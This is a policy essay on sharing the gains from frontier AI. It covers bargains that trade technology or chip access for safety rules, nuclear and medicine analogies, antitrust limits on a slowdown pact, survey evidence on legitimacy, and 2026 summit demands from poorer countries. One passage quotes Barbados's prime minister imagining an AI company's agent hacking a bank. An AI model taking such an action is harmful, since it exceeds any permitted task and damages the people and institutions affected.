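Sharing technology looks more promising when the recipient has to give something in return. In the model in *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, and the lagging state does no research of its own. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing. The lagging state gets useful technology without paying for the research, and the leader no longer has to worry about being overtaken. There are also fewer accidents, because the leader has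 already tested what it hands over.

Sharing technology can work where cash payments would fail. If the leader pays its rival to stop research, the gap between them widens until the rival can no longer threaten to compete, and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The rival expects this, so it will resume research before that point. The leader expects that too and stops paying even earlier, so the deal collapses before it starts. If the leader shares technology instead, the gap stays the same and the rival can still threaten to compete. Stafford and Trager also found cases where only money works.

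The gap between the leading and lagging states often has to be the right size for a deal to work. In one example, it works when the lagging state is two discoveries behind. If that state is only one behind, it would rather race, and if it is three behind, the leader would rather stop sharing. Malawi, which has no prospect of building frontier AI, could get nothing from such a bargain, because the bargain rewards countries that could become dangerous competitors. These are mostly not the countries that need help most.

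Gan considers what would happen if three competing companies published all their findings immediately. None could get ahead, so all three would slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. But the companies in the model are already equals, and the model leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the published findings and join the race.

### Access in return for safety rules

Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* applies this kind of bargain to American policy. The United States could offer other governments money, monitored use of its best models or military protection. In return, those governments would adopt safety rules, help stop the spread of dangerous systems or halt their riskiest projects. Justen also suggests using such deals to protect the American lead, so that American developers could slow down and do more safety work without falling behind.

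The United States could tailor its offer to each partner, providing a model one to three generations old, a narrow model for health care, or remote access that it can monitor and cut off. This flexibility protects the United States, but it makes the reward less valuable to a partner that must give something up permanently. After the American order of June 2026 cut off foreign users of Claude, a government might well hesitate to give up its own AI programme for access to American AI.

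Justen therefore distinguishes benefit sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which gives the other side real strength, such as a say in how the leader uses its most advanced systems. China would probably demand power-sharing before it stopped developing frontier AI, since it could otherwise lose both its own programme and the promised benefits. Justen recommends building trust through treaties, assets held by a third party and small, reversible steps. But a state with a decisive military advantage could break any of these commitments with little harm to itself, and its partners would know this before signing.

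Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes access to chips as the reward for regulating frontier AI. An international agency would check each country's regulation, and a country that did not meet the standard could not import the most advanced chips. Countries need new chips every few years, so suppliers would keep their bargaining power for longer than if they handed over a model. Chips would also be easier to control than nuclear equipment, because only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making AI chips, while between six and 59 manufacturers make each of the nuclear items under international export control.

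But countries that cannot buy chips have a strong reason to learn to make them, and a rule that only US allies could meet would look like an attempt to hold others back. Dennis and colleagues see promise in the general idea of tying benefits to compliance with safety protocols.

### Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments have tried a similar exchange with nuclear technology. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers help other countries use nuclear energy for electricity, medicine and farming. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote these uses and to check that nobody diverted nuclear material to weapons. The early conditions were weak, and in 1974 India exploded its first nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

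The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made the exchange more explicit. According to Stafford and Trager, the United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a treaty that would only have stopped the spread of nuclear weapons. Other governments, including several that could have built a bomb within a decade, refused to accept a permanent division between countries with and without nuclear weapons unless they got something in return. The final treaty commits its members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections.

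About 40 countries have the ability to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty may be one reason, but many of these countries also had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. Some historians doubt that help with civilian nuclear technology was part of a bargain. Swango (2014), whose work Stafford and Trager discuss, argues that the United States did not feel committed to helping treaty members when it ratified the treaty, and that it also helped some countries that had not joined.

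The statistical evidence is mixed. Stafford and Trager cite three studies, by Kroenig, Fuhrmann, and Brown and Kaplow, as evidence that countries that received nuclear assistance were more likely to seek weapons and eventually get them. Fuhrmann also found that countries that joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. Gibbons (2020) found that the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some states to join, particularly after India's test led most suppliers to require membership in a non-proliferation agreement. Nicholas Miller argued in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that the danger was overstated because civilian programmes, while giving countries useful skills, also made secret weapons work easier to detect and sanctions more costly.

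Both correlations may be misleading. A government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to ask for a reactor, so it may receive more help because of its plans, and one that never wanted a bomb loses little by joining the treaty. The studies therefore cannot show how many weapons programmes civilian help caused or prevented. Taken with the history, they still make conditional help that comes with inspections look considerably better than the loosely supervised help of the 1950s.

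AI would be harder to supervise than nuclear technology. Inspectors can measure uranium, and a power reactor needs fuel that is far from weapons grade, but the same chips can run hospital software or train a dangerous model. Inspectors might be able to monitor the largest training runs, which need huge data centres that outsiders can see, but they could not take back an open-weight model after its release.

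### Why medicines say little about races

Drug companies also race each other, but they usually cannot win by skipping safety tests, because regulators require trials before a drug goes on sale. If a bad drug gets through, it harms patients and the company that made it, but rarely the company's competitors. Entering the market late can also be very profitable. Lipitor was the fifth drug of its type on the American market and became the best-selling medicine in the world.

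Access schemes also benefited a different group. Licences for HIV drugs helped patients and generic manufacturers in countries where the originators earned little. They did not compensate a rival originator for losing the race to invent the next drug, so we cannot infer from their success whether such compensation would make anyone more careful.

The race for COVID-19 vaccines is a closer parallel to an AI race, because governments competed for prestige as well as health. Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before large trials had shown that it was safe and effective. A guaranteed share of other countries' vaccines might have made Russia less hasty, but nobody offered one, and Russia might have cared more about being first. The history of medicines is more useful for judging whether the winner of a race would keep a promise to share the gains.

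### Antitrust law and agreements between companies

AI companies that wanted to slow down together would also face a legal problem. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal pact by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

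Eleven days later, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal safety controls, outside auditors and regular meetings to set standards. It contains no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI. Gan doesn't expect it to slow the race, since each company still gains just as much by getting ahead, although the audits could make development safer in other ways.

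American courts condemn price-fixing between competitors outright, but they often weigh the benefits of joint research or technical standards against the harm to competition. Gan suggests separating rules on safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. The subscribers could reply that slower research means worse products for them. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

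A pact to share the prize would be even harder to defend under antitrust law than a pact on safety. It would slow the race by making each company less eager to beat the others, and antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from agreeing to compete less. Companies could instead buy stakes in one another, as Microsoft has in OpenAI, though regulators also examine such holdings. In the two-developer game, a stake has little effect if only one developer owns part of the other. The owner becomes careful only if it holds more than about 47 per cent of its rival, and the rival has as much reason to rush as before.

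Governments have more freedom than companies because they can write a common speed limit into law, or agree by treaty to share revenue between countries, without asking companies to make a private deal. A company can also sign a windfall clause without colluding with its rivals, but they will have little more reason to slow down unless the money reaches them.

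## Surveys and negotiations: whether sharing builds legitimacy

Paying poor countries would do little to slow a race between AI developers, but it might make people there more willing to accept a technology that others control. Many supporters of benefit sharing expect a share in the gains from frontier AI to have this effect on people and governments outside the United States and China.

For a developer to have legitimacy, people must believe it has the right to decide, not just feel grateful to it. According to the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, this belief can come from good results or from having a say in decisions.

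Suppose an American company gives every household in Malawi a free medical assistant, and deaths among young children fall by a tenth. The company alone decides what happens to patients' records, which languages the assistant speaks and when to replace it with a cheaper version. Malawians may be very glad to have the assistant and still deny that the company has any right to make those choices. If it starts giving bad advice, they have no other reason to accept the company's control. An elected board that ran a slightly worse assistant might keep its authority through a bad year, because people could vote its members out.

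People seem to judge international organisations by both their procedures and their performance. In a survey experiment in four countries, published in 2019, Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg varied how they described each, and found that both affected people's confidence in an organisation. Sharing AI's gains without giving people a say might therefore win some acceptance, though probably less than doing both.

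Researchers could test directly whether sharing builds legitimacy by promising a share of AI's gains to some people chosen at random, then asking everyone in the study whether a company should be free to train a more powerful model. The best-known surveys instead cover related questions, such as whether rich countries' citizens would share, who they think will gain from AI, and whether people who receive foreign help trust the giver more.

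### Would citizens of rich countries share?

Philip Clarke, Laurence Roope and colleagues surveyed more than 8,000 adults in seven rich countries around the start of 2021, when COVID-19 vaccines were scarce and most respondents were unvaccinated. In each country, about half said their government should donate some of its vaccines to poorer countries. Fewer were opposed, and many were undecided.

Janina Steinert and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment to find out what this support depended on. They showed 6,030 people in six European countries pairs of imaginary candidates for a vaccine and asked who should get it first. The candidates differed in age, risk of dying, type of work, and whether they lived in the respondent's own country or a poor one. People in all six countries favoured the candidate at greater risk, wherever that person lived. When the candidates were otherwise alike, respondents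 in France, Italy, Spain and Sweden tended to choose the one from the poor country, while Germans tended to choose the German.

People may answer a survey more generously than they would act if their own dose were at stake. Half of the people in these surveys supported donations, but their governments had already reserved most of the early supply for their own countries. Either leaders did not know what voters thought, or they expected voters to punish them for delays at home.

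Adrien Fabre, Thomas Douenne and Linus Mattauch (2025) looked for this kind of insincerity in attitudes to global redistribution. They told people in five Western countries what it would cost their country to join a worldwide carbon market that funded a basic income for everyone on Earth. Three-quarters of the Europeans and more than half of the Americans still supported it, and further experiments suggested that they meant it. A similar scheme for AI profits might therefore be more popular than politicians assume, although people may think that pollution creates a debt to others but that a company's profits do not.

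People also support sharing more readily when someone else pays for it. In a 2017 Gallup and Northeastern University survey of about 3,300 Americans, 48 per cent supported a basic income for workers who lost their jobs to AI. Of those supporters, 80 per cent wanted companies that gained from AI to pay higher taxes to fund it, but only 46 per cent would pay more tax themselves. The question concerned American workers, so the results are weak evidence of support for sending the money abroad.

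### Who people expect to gain

In April 2025, the Pew Research Center published a report comparing the views of 5,410 American adults with those of about 1,000 AI experts. Among the public, 24 per cent thought AI would benefit them personally and 43 per cent thought it would harm them, while 76 per cent of the experts expected to benefit.

Living in the country that profits most from AI is not enough to win people over, since Americans are among the least enthusiastic about it. In a 2024 Ipsos survey that Stanford's AI Index reported, 39 per cent of Americans thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 83 per cent of Chinese, 80 per cent of Indonesians and 77 per cent of Thais. Americans may be sceptical because they do not expect the profits to reach them, which would support the idea that a personal share makes AI more acceptable. But countries also differ in how optimistic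 people are about technology in general. The survey question was also about products, and someone who likes a chatbot may still object to the power of the company that makes it.

Another Pew survey, from spring 2025, came closer to asking who should have the right to decide. Across 25 countries, a median of 53 per cent of people trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China, although these two countries supply most of the world's AI. Nine of the 25 countries belong to the EU, which raised its score. Even so, the results suggest that supplying a useful technology does not by itself persuade people to trust the supplier to regulate it.

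### Do recipients trust the giver more?

The best evidence on how recipients respond comes from vaccines. Elena Barham and colleagues surveyed people in six Latin American countries in January 2021 and again in May, after vaccination had begun. Among people who had received a vaccine, trust rose in the government of the country that developed it. Telling respondents which countries had supplied the most doses also raised trust in those suppliers, and China gained the most. Trust rose mainly because people became more likely to believe the supplier wanted to serve the common good. Latin American governments had bought most of these doses, so a supplier can apparently earn trust by delivering on time even when it charges.

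HIV treatment seems to have had a similar effect. Benjamin Goldsmith, Yusaku Horiuchi and Terence Wood (2014) found that American aid through PEPFAR substantially improved opinions of the United States in the countries that received it. Washington might have sent more aid to countries that already liked the United States, so the researchers used the severity of each country's HIV epidemic to isolate the aid that followed medical need.

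But people can think better of a donor without agreeing with it more. Simone Dietrich, Minhaj Mahmud and Matthew Winters (2018) told a randomly chosen group of people in Bangladesh that the United States had paid for a network of health clinics. Their general opinion of the United States improved slightly, but their views on its foreign policy did not change. A government or company that shares AI could likewise become more popular without persuading people that it should decide how fast to develop the technology.

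### What poorer countries asked for

In 2026, governments had three large opportunities to state their demands directly. One was the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which delegations from 163 countries attended in Geneva on 6 and 7 July (CADE, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*). UN Secretary-General António Guterres said it was the first international discussion of AI for 111 of the participating countries (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). In more than 1,500 written submissions before the dialogue, governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups, including civil society and companies, put safety first (Compare the Cloud, *UN launches global AI governance dialogue*, 2026).

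Capacity means the skills, computers, data and institutions that a country needs to adapt AI or check whether it works. In the G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), Uruguay, speaking for more than 130 developing countries, predicted that the next divide would be over "the capacity to shape technology" rather than access to it. The group asked for technology transfer and new funding sources, but accepted that contributions would be voluntary. It called the UN the most legitimate forum for cooperation on AI. In April the group had made a more modest request for travel support so that poorer countries could attend.

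Individual delegates went further in a session on AI divides, according to the automatic transcript the UN published as *Bridging AI divides* (2026). Bangladesh wanted the least-developed countries to be "co-authors of global AI governance". Pakistan's minister called for an end to the era of "you decide, we receive" and warned of a permanent order in which most nations follow rules that others make. Botswana's minister objected that speakers kept advising developing countries to find partners, when those countries needed a fund. The table sorts some of the demands.

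| Speaker | Money | Access | Capacity | A say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G77, Geneva | Voluntary financing | Fair access to data and infrastructure | Stronger universities, regulators and research centres | Participation by all countries, through the UN |
| Bangladesh, Geneva | A global AI fund | Cheap computing power and frontier technology for the poorest countries | Local innovation hubs and skills | Seats on bodies that set standards |
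| Pakistan, Geneva | – | Open models, data and standards | Tools for testing AI | Joint ownership and design |
| Botswana, Geneva | A global AI fund | – | Infrastructure | – |
| South Africa, Geneva | Investment | Data and computing power | AI developers and researchers as well as users | – |
| Barbados, Bridgetown | Compensation for harm | – | – | A voice in the rules and power to cut off a model |

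These speakers mostly wanted to help write standards and to have enough expertise to do so. None asked for a vote on whether a company may train its next model, perhaps because they thought a veto was unrealistic or cared more about development. Delegates also have an obvious reason to ask for money, and their speeches do not show what their citizens would accept.

Giving governments a say may not give their citizens one, either. Three legal scholars who read the Geneva statements note in *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the Group of 77 did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. The EU and Australia did refer to human rights, as did Uruguay, speaking for itself. The scholars thought access to technology was the only recurring theme on which countries might make real commitments.

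El Salvador was content with results. Its vice-president, Félix Ulloa, told the Geneva session that the president had arranged with Elon Musk for every state-school pupil to have a free AI tutor from xAI. He presented this as a success and did not mention any Salvadoran control over the tutor. He added that some pupils in the mountains had used their new government laptops to play solitaire because they could not get online.

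#### Shanghai and Bridgetown

At Shanghai's World AI Conference, which opened on 17 July, countries signed the agreement to set up China's proposed AI cooperation organisation. The closing text, *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026), deplores the "unfair distribution of power" and calls for equal rights and opportunities for all countries. China wrote this text as host, so it is weak evidence of what the guests wanted. Mongolia's former president, Nambaryn Enkhbayar, argued more specifically that countries must be able to develop AI before they regulate it, according to *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026).

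The emphasis shifted towards harm at a summit on AI safety that Barbados and the UN held in Bridgetown on 23 November. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, complained that small states often have no chance to influence rules that affect them. She told an interviewer that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that the government should be able to cut off a company's models in an emergency. She wanted the right to switch a system off to be "a condition of the sale". That right would give a small country real power over one supplier without a seat on its board.

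Small states have good reason to worry about harm. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. A share of AI's profits would not make up for the failure of a banking system that nobody could repair. The Bridgetown summit's organisers planned no negotiated outcome, and the summit ended with a call for talks on a common framework for managing AI's risks.

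Giving everyone a say also makes agreement harder. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that the UN's dialogue is legitimate because all countries take part on equal terms, but that for the same reason it tends to settle on positions that no country objects to. Governments will try to reach more substantial common positions when they meet again in New York in May 2027.

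### Does sharing entrench dependence?

Some critics think benefit sharing could worsen the imbalance of power. Wiaterek and Snoeij argue that the United States and China can use it, like foreign aid, to win allies and tie them to American or Chinese suppliers. They also argue that the word "benefits" hides the extraction behind AI's profits. In *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), Southern campaigners from the Forum and the Global South Alliance list what the industry takes from poorer countries: minerals, land, energy, water and badly paid work on training data. The campaigners conclude that the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy" and want publicly owned computing power instead of corporate gifts.

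The market is concentrated. Third World Network cites an estimate by RAND, an American research organisation, that American models received about 93 per cent of visits to the main chatbot sites in August 2025 and Chinese models about 6 per cent. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) observes that countries that want an alternative to closed American systems mostly have to choose open Chinese ones.

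Donors have also used aid to gain influence. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker (2006) found that American aid to a developing country rose by 59 per cent while it held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. The United States was presumably paying for votes. A government can sell its vote without its citizens believing that the buyer has a right to lead, so this kind of sharing may produce compliance without legitimacy.

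Others reply that people should not have to wait for equal power before they benefit. In Geneva, Urvashi Aneja, founder of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, argued that some dependence is inevitable in every industry, and that what matters is whether a country can manage it on its own terms. Aneja wanted countries to be able to test AI systems themselves so they could reject bad ones. Brazil's technology ambassador, Eugênio Vargas Garcia, said that perhaps only two countries could build everything AI requires, and advised the rest to reduce their dependence step by step.

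A simple calculation shows when the reply works. Suppose rented AI is worth $100 million a year to a country, starting now. If the country builds its own system instead, it gets nothing for eight years and then $150 million a year. Over 15 years, renting brings $1.5 billion and building brings $1.05 billion. If the country rents while it builds and then switches, it gets $1.85 billion, less the cost of doing both. But if it only rents and the supplier cuts it off after five years, it gets $500 million and has no system of its own.

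So the critics are right about deals that stop a country from building its own systems or switching to another, for example through exclusive contracts or data that it cannot move. They are less convincing when they object to any partial gain. HIV campaigners split over voluntary licences for much the same reasons. In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), South Centre asked for money and technology transfer now, together with an equal voice in the rules. It also wanted developing countries to control how others use their national data, which would give them something to bargain with.

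### Did sharing improve drug companies' reputations?

Drug companies have granted licences and donated medicines for more than two decades, yet the American public thinks badly of them. In Gallup's yearly survey, 27 per cent of Americans viewed the drug industry positively in 2019 and 58 per cent negatively, the worst result of 25 industries. The positive share rose to about a third in 2020, as companies raced to develop vaccines, but fell to 18 per cent in 2023. Americans probably judge these companies by what they pay at the pharmacy, and few are likely to know about licences that lower prices in countries such as Zambia.

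Patient organisations know the companies better. PatientView, a British research firm, surveys them every year on the industry's reputation. The share that called it good or excellent rose from 46 per cent in 2019 to 60 per cent in 2021, which suggests that new vaccines did more for the industry's reputation than years of licensing had. ViiV, which licensed its main HIV drug to the Medicines Patent Pool, has often ranked first among the companies. Its licences may have helped, but it also works only on HIV and keeps in close contact with patient groups, some of which receive money from drug companies.

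AstraZeneca sold its COVID-19 vaccine at no profit, yet in March 2021, after reports of rare blood clots, YouGov found that 61 per cent of French people and 55 per cent of Germans considered it unsafe. An AI company that gave its products away could lose goodwill just as fast after one serious accident.

The Access to Medicine Index measures what companies do for patients, not what patients think of them, so it cannot settle whether sharing builds legitimacy. Its publisher has offered it as a model for encouraging wider use of AI health tools (Access to Medicine Foundation's *Jayasree K. Iyer to speak at summit on clinical AI* (2025)). Such a ranking might influence investors and staff, but these surveys give little reason to expect it to change a company's standing with the public.

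### When a promise wins acceptance and nobody keeps it

People can respond to a promise long before anyone has to pay. In 2009 rich countries promised to raise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries deal with climate change. The promise helped win those countries' support for the Paris Agreement of 2015. By the OECD's count, rich countries raised $83 billion in 2020 and first passed $100 billion in 2022. Developing countries could not retroactively withdraw their support for the years when the money fell short, and their negotiators have cited the broken promise ever since.

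AI companies could do the same on a larger scale. A company that signed a windfall clause would gain goodwill at once, but might owe nothing for decades. In the meantime, a government might let it build data centres, give it health records for training, or drop a planned tax. If the company and the distributor later cancelled the clause, the government would have made these concessions for nothing. Citizens who had trusted the promise would also have less reason to believe the next one, even from a more honest company.

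Governments can reduce this danger by giving their side of the bargain in stages. Suppose a health ministry agrees to share ten million patient records in return for computers and training over ten years. If it hands over all the records in the first year, it has to rely on the company's honesty for the other nine. If it hands over a million each year, after checking that the computers have arrived, a company that fails to deliver won't get the next million. The ministry still can't take back the records it has already shared, since nobody can reliably remove them from a trained model. Staging also doesn't help a country that has no valuable data and whose hospitals already run on the company's software, because it has nothing left to withhold.
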